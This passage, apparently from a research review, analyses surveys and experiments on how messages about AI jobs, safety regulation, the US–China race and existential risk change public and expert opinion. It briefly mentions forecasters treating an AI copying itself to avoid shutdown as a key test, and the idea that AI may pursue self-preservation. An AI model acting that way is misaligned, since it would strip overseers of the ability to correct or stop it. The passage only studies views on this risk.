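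The question about intervention is also an imprecise measure of which side persuaded people, because the optimistic politician promised to intervene too, by promoting AI. A participant could therefore say yes for opposite reasons. When people chose from a list of nine policies, all three statements slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, redistribution and education. Only the optimistic and balanced statements raised support for innovation tax credits, by 3.3 and 3.6 points. Readers of the pessimistic statement supported taxing robots more than readers of the optimistic one did.

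### Petitions

Participants could then say whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which repeated the arguments of the three statements. In the control group, 17% chose the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one, 12% the optimistic one and 55% none. The table shows how each statement changed these shares, in percentage points.

| Choice | After optimistic statement | After balanced statement | After pessimistic statement |
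|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic petition | −1.3 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
| Balanced petition | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 | +0.9 |
| No petition | +3.0 | +3.5 | −0.8 |

The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign anything. The drop came mainly from people who had no clear view of AI beforehand. People may see less reason to campaign about AI after learning that its future is uncertain, and no reason after reading that it will go well.

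Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces political mobilisation, but the pessimistic statement did not reduce it. The effect also appeared mainly in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced statements each cut willingness to sign by 5.1 points. None of the falls in Germany and Italy was significant.

Few of the people who said they would sign went on to do so. Of the 320 who signed on the website, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not link these signatures to the statements people had read, so the trial can't show whether any statement affected the actual signatures.

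Some participants dropped out at a quiz that came after the statements and that the control group did not have to take. Those who left were younger and less educated than those who stayed. When the researchers reweighted the other groups to match the control group, the results became slightly stronger, so the dropout is unlikely to explain them.

### Why people on the other side moved more

Before showing participants a statement, Battiston and colleagues asked them how automation and AI were affecting jobs. An AI model classed 37% of the written answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced, 11% as optimistic, and most of the rest as "don't know".

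The effects depended heavily on these prior beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic and balanced statements increased mentions of job losses mostly among optimists. There was little sign that people held their views more strongly after reading something they disagreed with.

The theory of competing frames offers an explanation. Someone who already worries about job losses gives them a lot of weight, so another warning can't add much. An optimist may hardly have thought about them, so a warning could have more effect. There is also a ceiling effect, because pessimists who would have said yes to intervention anyway can't give a stronger answer.

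Another explanation is that people repeated what they had just read. They had to answer every quiz question about the statement correctly before continuing, and the researchers say the quiz was partly meant to reinforce the message. Pessimists would have mentioned jobs anyway, but optimists who mentioned them may have been recalling the politician's words rather than changing their minds.

If the pattern is real, public opinion before a debate affects which side gains more from it. In their 2026 survey of American voters, Toscano and Stone found that 36% saw AI as a big threat, 35% saw it as concerning, and 8% found it exciting. When most voters are already worried, a reassuring message could change more minds than a warning could, provided they believe it.

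### Do the statements reduce polarisation?

Battiston and colleagues argue that political messages about AI bring people together, and that this helps to explain why parties have not made it a central issue. They measure polarisation with an index:

polarisation = 4 × share choosing the optimistic petition × share choosing the pessimistic petition

The index is 1 if half of the people choose each of these petitions, and 0 if either petition is chosen by nobody. It fell by 0.037 after the optimistic statement and by 0.095 after the balanced one, and rose by 0.013 after the pessimistic one. The researchers give no standard errors for these changes.

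The fall in the index after the balanced statement is weak evidence that people moved towards the middle, because the index also falls when people on one side stop signing but keep their opinions. The optimistic petition lost 3.4 points of support, but the balanced petition gained only 1.3, which could be due to chance, and the share choosing no petition rose by 3.5.

The results by prior belief support the claim better. If optimists become more worried after a warning, and pessimists become less keen on intervention after a reassurance, the two groups move closer together. But the experiment assigned the statements at random, and its fictitious politician had no party. Outside the experiment, optimists may mostly hear other optimists, and they may pay more attention to a politician's party than to the argument.

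Polarisation rose among people over 65, people not in work or education, people with negative feelings about technology and people whose jobs are highly exposed to AI. Among the over-65s, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points, about four standard errors. Overall, the trial suggests that one statement from an unknown politician does not usually polarise people. It does not show what would happen if rival parties campaigned on AI for months.

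### Safety against innovation and hype

Battiston and colleagues' statements were about jobs. No published trial appears to have tested a warning of catastrophe against the claim that the danger is hype, with separate groups seeing each message, both, or neither. Such a trial would have to be large, because testing whether one message weakens the other means comparing four averages instead of two, which doubles the number of people needed in each group. Reliably detecting an interaction of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 3,100 people per group, or 12,500 in all.

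*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, partly tested how people respond to the claim that rules will hurt innovation. Between July 30 and August 7, 2025, 1,202 American adults each read ten arguments about a proposal to require AI programs to pass a test before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The arguments alternated between for and against, in the order shown in the table.

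| Argument for testing | Found it convincing | Argument against testing | Found it convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should act before AI does harm | 83% | Caution will hurt innovation | 60% |
| Companies cut corners to beat competitors | 84% | Industry can deal with risks faster than government | 64% |
| Faulty AI has already wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud | 84% | Existing laws can deal with mistakes | 62% |
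| Companies have used AI to harm their customers | 82% | Companies that harm customers will lose them | 59% |
| AI can be biased against some groups | 77% | Officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69% |

Many people found both sides convincing. Since 83% accepted the first argument for testing and 60% accepted the reply about innovation, at least 43% must have accepted both. At the end, 79% favoured the testing proposal, although the last argument people heard was against it. The best opposing argument, about biased officials, convinced 73% of Republicans, yet 84% of Republicans favoured testing.

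This fits the prediction that the stronger side wins, but the survey had no control group and did not ask people about the proposal before presenting the arguments. Support might already have been 79%, or the arguments might have raised or lowered it. People may also call an argument convincing without changing their minds. Support was about as high in March 2024, when 81% supported testing in a similar survey, according to Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Experts from both sides had reviewed the arguments, so the researchers are less likely to have given opponents a weak case.

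Other tests have sometimes used a weak case for AI. In Engagious's focus groups, participants disbelieved many of the techno-optimist script's promises about health, food and the economy. A safety message that beats such a script might do worse against one that promises less, or against the argument that rules would let China pull ahead.

Other researchers ask people to choose directly between safety and innovation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a conjoint experiment, in which participants compare two proposals whose features vary. The proposals may aim to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation, be written by governments or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally. This design can separate the appeal of safety from distrust of the companies, which a simple poll question can't do.

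In a May 2026 Fox News poll, most registered voters thought protecting the public interest should take priority over promoting innovation. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, in which mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative and having no regulation always lost. The institute is an advocacy group and chose the alternatives itself. A forced choice also measures only which option people prefer, so some people who chose safety standards may still have found the case for innovation persuasive.

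## Does the argument about racing China weaken support for safety?

Opponents of AI rules in the United States often argue that the rules would let China take the lead. Most Americans think it matters that their country leads in AI, yet most choose safety rules when a pollster makes them pick one or the other. That result does not measure how much the argument about China changes people's views, and no published randomised trial appears to have tested its effect on support for safety rules. The most direct evidence is a 2024 poll in which voters answered the same question before and after hearing about the Chinese threat. Support for limits on AI fell by 16 percentage points, but half of voters still wanted them.

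### Two arguments about the race

The race argument is that safety rules can make a country less safe. They slow its AI companies down, so a rival without the same rules takes the lead, and a hostile government with the best AI may be a greater danger than the accidents the rules would have prevented. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of this argument, quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wanted America to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the China scholar Samm Sacks describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

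The opposing argument is that the race creates the danger, because companies and governments that fear being overtaken cut corners on safety, and each side's haste gives the other a reason to hurry. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries could come to favour a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest, as they realise how much uncontrolled AI could harm them.

The strength of the argument about racing China depends largely on whether the winner could control the AI it built. If it could, coming first would be valuable and coming second might be disastrous, but otherwise neither country would gain from winning. People also disagree about whether safety rules slow companies down much, and about whether China is competing in the way Americans imagine.

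### The arms race experiment of 2018

Baobao Zhang, who later ran the study of job forecasts with Menon, and Allan Dafoe tested both arguments on 2,000 American adults in 2018. Center for the Governance of AI (2019) published the results, with funding from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and the foundation Good Ventures. Everyone read a sentence saying that an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. The control group read nothing more, and the other participants read one of three messages:

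- The nationalist message said that the United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The arms race warning said that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not understand or control, which could cause catastrophic accidents involving nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
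- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but that researchers could also create AI for the good of the world.

Participants then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The table uses the answers in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. In the means, each "don't know" counts as the overall average, as the Center's *Appendix A* describes.

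| Message | People | Invest more: mean | Invest more: agree | Cooperate: mean | Cooperate: agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 0.61 | 49% | 0.55 | 49% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 0.54 | 48% | 0.46 | 46% |
| Arms race warning (Musk) | 493 | 0.45 | 46% | 0.61 | 50% |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 492 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.60 | 51% |

According to Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the arms race warning lowered agreement with more military investment by 27%, and the other messages did little. But the 27% is not a change in percentage points. The share of people who agreed fell by only 3 points, while the share who disagreed rose by 6, from 14% to 20%. The reported figure matches the relative fall in the mean score:

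(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 ≈ 27%.

A percentage like this depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, the means would be 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5%. The effect is easier to judge as a fall of 0.17 scale points, or about 0.15 standard deviations, which is small.

The fall might also be due to chance, because Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons, testing three messages against the control group on two statements. The fall is about 2.4 standard errors, which would be fairly convincing in a single test. With six comparisons, at least one would look this strong by chance in about one in ten such experiments.

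The common-humanity message gives another reason for doubt, because it contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents verbatim, yet its readers supported military investment as much as the control group did. If the warning that quoted Musk on a third world war did change minds, the paragraph about accidents alone was not enough to do it. Musk's quotation blamed the race directly, while Hawking's was about AI in general and ended hopefully. Readers may also have responded to Musk and Hawking themselves.

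The nationalist message is the closest of the three to the race argument, and it had no clear effect. People who read it supported both military investment and cooperation slightly less than the control group did, but chance could explain both differences. Perhaps the opening sentence about an arms race had already made everyone think about falling behind, leaving the message little to add. The experiment also can't show whether the race argument weakens support for safety rules at home, because Zhang and Dafoe asked about military spending and diplomacy instead.

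### Investment and cooperation together

Across all four groups, the correlation between support for investment in military AI and support for cooperation with China was −0.05, so people who wanted more investment were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. If everyone had seen the two policies as opposites, the correlation would have been close to −1.

Zhang and Dafoe conclude that many people did not see investment and cooperation as mutually exclusive. That is plausible, but some people agree with almost any survey statement, which could hide a real tension between the two policies. The report also states that 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured investment. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero, which would put the share closer to half.

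The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of −0.12 among people who read the arms race warning and −0.06 in the control group. Zhang and Dafoe say the warning made people more likely to see a conflict between the policies. But with about 500 people in each group, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance.

### How much Americans want to lead

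More recent surveys also suggest that people want both safety and the lead. In the spring of 2025, the research institute RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% answered 10 and 72% answered 6 or more. Levels of concern about a Chinese lead were almost identical. RAND funded the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

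RAND reports no randomised wordings, so its survey measures attitudes but does not test any argument. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership was more important, but they were no more worried about China. RAND infers from this that worry about a Chinese lead comes from a broader sense of rivalry rather than from fears about AI.

Enthusiasm for leading looks weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. In that survey, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not important at all. The different scales may explain most of the gap with RAND. Pew, whose main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts, also found that 36% thought China was ahead and only 12% thought the United States was. Warning that rules would make the United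 States lose its lead may have little effect on people who think China is already ahead.

People can want America to stay ahead of China without wanting fewer rules. In a January 2025 poll by the AI Policy Institute (2025), 45% of respondents preferred to stay ahead by holding China back with export controls and security requirements, while 25% preferred to speed America up with subsidies and less regulation.

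### Safety or the lead

Some pollsters ask voters to choose between stricter AI rules and American competitiveness. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research on April 3–7, 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead over China as a result. Support was lower among Republicans but still exceeded opposition. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority also preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. Change Research names no client for either survey.

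Asking voters to choose between rules and a lead over China doesn't measure how persuasive the race argument is. Suppose 60% choose the rules. If 80% would have supported the same rules in a question that left China out, mentioning China may have lowered support by 20 points. If 60% would have supported them anyway, mentioning China didn't lower support. A pollster could tell these cases apart by leaving China out of the question for a random half of the sample.

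A forced choice also assumes that rules would make America lose the lead, which is the point the two sides dispute. Voters who don't believe it still have to pick an answer, and many may pick safety because they think America would lose nothing by it.

The AI Policy Institute says it paired most policies in its June 2026 survey with their strongest objection. But the question that asked people to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation did not mention China. Another question began with the argument that government should help companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors", though the answer options did not mention them. On that question, 69% still preferred to focus on safety reviews, against 19% who preferred to focus on opportunity.

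China came up most directly in a question in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) about working with other countries on shared safety standards. The question included opponents' fear that agreements would slow America down while adversaries like China developed AI without restrictions. Cooperation had 55% in favour and 26% against. A formal safety review at home, which the survey paired with objections about red tape and innovation, had 65% support. The 10-point difference may not be due to the argument about China, because the policies also differed and some voters may simply dislike international agreements.

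Republicans' support for working with other countries on AI depends a great deal on how the question is worded. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether America should coordinate with other countries or act independently, six in ten Republicans chose acting independently. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, more Republicans supported shared safety standards (49%) than opposed them (33%).

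Sponsors may also choose questions that suit them. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll paid for by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work is threatened by AI. The poll found more support for safeguards than for the view that leading China in technology is important. But someone can hold both views, so the comparison does not show which they would give up if they had to choose.

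### Asking again after mentioning China

The 2024 poll came from the other side of the debate. McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich360, the company of the former Republican speaker Newt Gingrich, surveyed 2,000 registered voters on May 11–14 for America's New Majority Project. They asked whether policy should let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or limit its development. Next they told voters that slowing down could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader, and asked which was the greater risk. They then asked whether the Chinese Communist Party would keep to an international agreement, and repeated the first question.

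The results appear in America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024):

| Preferred policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| As quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Limits on development | 66% | 50% |
| Don't know | 15% | 17% |

The shift is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 2,000 people. Support for speed rose among Republicans (from 19% to 35%) and Democrats (from 24% to 36%), but hardly at all among Generation Z (from 34% to 35%).

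The poll had no control group, however, and the repeated question began with "Now", which hinted that voters might want to reconsider. Voters also heard only one side, and a reply that the race itself is dangerous might have undone some of the shift. But some voters may have stuck to their first answer to appear consistent, which would make the argument look weaker than it is.

A Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness, seems to show a similar shift. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous AI weapons, but 53% would support it if other countries built them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes this as opinions changing, but a person can oppose such weapons while no country has them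 and want them once a rival does, without changing their mind.

The same people might welcome a treaty that stopped every country. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, 60% to 64% found each argument against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons convincing, including the argument that restraint could give enemies an advantage, but 74% still favoured the treaty, down from 81% in 2024.

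### Recent randomised studies

A few newer experiments study rivalry between countries, but they measure other outcomes. *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, by Zhang and Zu, reports a pilot with 199 Americans that randomly varied whether an advanced technology, such as an AI system, belonged to the United States, a friendly country or a competitor. Support for encouraging its use averaged 3.5 for domestic technology and 2.6 for a competitor's. Rivalry made people want to restrict the rival's technology, which is different from wanting fewer rules for their own.

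*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports an even smaller pilot with 42 people from a LessWrong channel. Those who first imagined a crisis between the United States and China rated cooperation between the two countries as more likely (p = 0.04). But people can expect cooperation without supporting it, and 38% of those who read the scenario authorised a military strike in it.

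Fear of AI may not make people want to disarm. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a preregistered survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what it had predicted. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that some people respond to a dangerous technology by wanting their own side to have it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* surveyed people in seven countries and found that general support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. The race argument depends on the assumption that China would not accept limits. Chinese public opinion gives little support to that assumption, though it may have little influence on the Chinese government's actions. However, in the 2024 poll, 74% of American voters had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep to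 an agreement limiting AI.

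## Who changes their mind, the unconcerned or the already worried?

People who have heard little about AI risk seem to change their minds more readily than people who know the arguments well. The main evidence comes from one audience of 89 people, and it concerns how much they knew, not how worried they were. It is harder to say whether worried or unconcerned people change their views more, because equally strong evidence changes low, middle and high estimates of the risk by different amounts.

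"Unconcerned" can also mean several things. Some people think AI could well cause a catastrophe but give it little priority, like the voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely but cared more about other issues. Some have never come across the arguments, so their low estimate of the risk is a guess. Others know the arguments and think they are wrong. A well-read sceptic will learn nothing from a short article that may be news to someone who has never heard the case for worry.

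In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% therefore agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

The same survey suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the experts' scepticism. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Experts who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Worry may also lead people to read about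 these ideas, and about a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, who read about them as part of their job.

### Equal evidence, unequal movement

Suppose four people read the same report about a dangerous AI system, and each doubles their estimate of the odds of catastrophe. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Someone who put the risk at 20% started with odds of 20 to 80. Doubling them gives 40 to 80, a probability of 40/120, or 33%.

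| Estimate before | Odds before | Odds after | Estimate after | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 to 98 | 4 to 98 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 20 to 80 | 40 to 80 | 33% | 13 |
| 50% | 50 to 50 | 100 to 50 | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 90 to 10 | 180 to 10 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

All four have responded equally to the evidence, in that their odds have changed by the same factor, yet the person at 50% rises nearly nine times as many percentage points as the person at 2%. A researcher who compares percentage points would conclude that the unconcerned are stubborn and the undecided are easy to persuade, while one who compares percentage changes would conclude the opposite, because the lowest estimate nearly doubles and the highest grows by a twentieth.

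Surveys that ask people to choose a range instead of an exact number can hide some of this movement. In the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, the people who started at 2% and 90% would each have chosen the same range both times, so only people nearer the middle could have seemed persuaded.

The ceiling effect in that survey's question about global priorities is a more extreme version of the same problem. Overall agreement had little room to rise, but the share who *strongly* agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People who already agreed could still agree more strongly, which a yes-or-no question would have missed. Sceptics face a similar limit at the bottom of a scale, since they can't go below zero however unconvincing they find a warning.

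Regression to the mean can make the unconcerned look easier to persuade than they are. Any answer is partly due to chance, so people who give an extreme one tend to give a more moderate one the next time. Suppose the average estimate stays at 24%, and first and second answers correlate at 0.8. People who first said 2% would then average about 6% the second time, and people who first said 90% would average about 77%, even if nobody had read anything. In a study without a control group, a warning would appear to have alarmed the unconcerned and reassured the worried. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing people who started low and read the warning with people who started low and did not.

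### Newcomers and experts at Harvard

Kestin and Soares asked their audience how much they had already heard about the arguments for existential risk from AI. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, then Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be safer because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end. Risk estimates rose by an average of 6.4 points, but the rise was very uneven.

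| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing before, and raised their estimate.)

Nine of the 15 people with little familiarity raised their estimates, and none of the ten self-described experts did. If familiarity made no difference, all nine increases would occur in the low-familiarity group only about once in 400 times. The fall among experts is much less certain because it comes from only two people. If each had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, both would have lowered it one time in four.

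The simplest explanation is that experts had already heard the arguments, so the event gave them less new information. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have gained more from the counterarguments.

People's estimates of the risk before the event did not significantly predict who shifted, and newcomers had started with estimates similar to everyone else's. This suggests that the event persuaded the uninformed more than the unconcerned. But few people in the audience were unconcerned. Before the event, 57% put the risk at 40% or higher. In the audience, 93% agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Newcomers who choose to attend such a talk may also be unusually ready to believe the speaker.

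Participants also answered the familiarity question only after the event, so someone whose estimate had just jumped might have concluded that they had known very little beforehand. Without a control group, some of the pattern in the table could come from newcomers feeling more pressure than experts to agree with Soares, who was also an author of the study.

Newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But newcomers could equally have become more confident because they were hearing a fluent case for the first time and hadn't yet heard its best critics at length.

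### Forecasters who argued for months

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has tested what happens when people argue with their critics at length. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on dangers such as AI and nuclear war, and the others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. Participants debated in teams and explained their reasoning in writing, and the institute offered money for persuasive explanations.

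When the tournament ended, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to a summary by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

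In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One doubted that written threads could handle such complex disagreements, and another wondered whether team identities had made people stubborn. Outside critics thought the superforecasters had not properly absorbed the case for worry.

The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts, mainly through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and held moderated video calls with someone from the other side.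 The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100. The term meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
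| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried participants, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The worried participants' median moved 250 times as far as the sceptics' in percentage points. The two moves were much closer in odds, which rose by a factor of 1.2 for the sceptics and fell by a factor of 1.33 for the worried participants. Even so, the median sceptic would need nearly eight more pieces of evidence, each doubling the odds, to reach 20%.

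The sceptics did not clearly move. Five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the group's mean forecast fell while its median rose. Among the concerned forecasters, six lowered their forecasts and nobody raised them, but the arguments were not the main reason. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI after GPT-4 came out that spring. A fourth had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arose. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that fell outside the definition of catastrophe, which lowered their forecast without necessarily making them less worried. The sixth gave no reason. Without a control group of forecasters who followed the news but took no part in the debates, we can't tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

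These comparisons also depend on taking very small probabilities literally. A reader of the tournament announcement pointed out that in the institute's survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that practised forecasters were probably less susceptible to this effect. Still, the same person may look like a firm sceptic when answering in odds and mildly worried when answering in percentages.

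### What kept the two sides apart

Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main problem. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their accounts of their opponents' arguments mostly matched the opponents' own. However, one reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first argument, that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right.

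The groups also meant the same thing by a catastrophe. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said the tournament team had spent about six months writing detailed definitions to prevent differences in interpretation.

Timing explained much more of the disagreement, since many of the sceptics also thought AI very dangerous but did not expect the danger soon. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the worried. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2450 among sceptics but 2045 among the worried. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse within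 the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

Assuming that powerful AI would arrive sooner did not close the gap by itself. In a survey after the tournament, participants imagined that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Sceptics in the later project also thought that even an advanced AI would find it hard to kill everyone, and that people would probably learn to control it.

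These disagreements came from different ideas of what counts as evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many animal species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. A reader of the institute's summary objected that this may not be a difference in outlook, because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory when past events support the other side.

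Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said such a finding would make them more worried, and the worried group would be reassured if there had been none by 2030. But on average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

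Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%. A 10% chance of moving to 1% already gives an average of 0.1%, even if their estimate would otherwise fall to zero. If they thought such evidence was likely, their estimate should already be higher.

Karger and colleagues suggest that the tournament may also have changed so few minds because people look for evidence that confirms what they believe, especially about the distant future, where nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

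By 2025 some of the short-run forecasts could be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found that both sides had underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. But across all 38 questions with known answers, the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long run. The sceptics' underestimates of AI progress are therefore not enough to show that they were wrong about extinction.

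The sceptics still cared about AI risk, even though their estimates were low. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When tournament participants divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, even the superforecasters gave AI the largest share. Campaigners may be able to win such people's support for safety research without changing their estimates.

### Backlash

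Some campaigners fear that warnings will make sceptics more sceptical. Researchers call it backlash when a message moves people away from the view it argues for. In Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010), conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence, and each side reported becoming more certain that it was right. However, people's reports of how their own views have changed are often wrong.

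Larger experiments have since found little backlash. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none backfired. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reported three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, which also found no backlash. Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that people on opposite sides usually move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they get the same information. They still disagree afterwards because they started from different positions.

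Even conspiracy theorists, whom many researchers had thought unreachable, respond to evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which an AI system answered each believer's own reasons with tailored facts, producing a large and lasting drop in belief. The effect did not depend on people knowing that they were talking to a machine.

To find backlash against warnings about AI, researchers would have to compare sceptics who read a warning with similar sceptics who did not, rather than only count the people who became less worried, because estimates can fall for other reasons. In the AI Impacts survey, 15% of participants lowered their estimates, but some of them had probably just failed to repeat their earlier answer. Four sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also lowered their forecasts, but they had spent weeks refining the case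 against worry as well as hearing the case for it.

None of the AI experiments described so far shows clear backlash. The nearest case is the nationalist message of 2018. Its readers were slightly less keen on military AI than the control group, but chance could explain the difference. In the trial by Battiston and colleagues, warnings about jobs mostly affected people who had started out optimistic, which is the opposite of what backlash would produce.

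Risk estimates are a poor measure of backlash among the firmest sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can lower that estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points, however strongly they reject a warning. Any backlash would be easier to see in their support for regulation or their trust in the people who warned them.

### Republicans and Democrats

If Coppock is right, a message about AI should usually move Republicans and Democrats in the same direction. In the 2024 poll for America's New Majority Project, support for rapid AI development did rise in both parties after voters heard about the Chinese threat. Engagious's focus groups are evidence against Coppock's view, because the executives' warnings convinced liberals more than conservatives, but nobody measured participants' views before and after.

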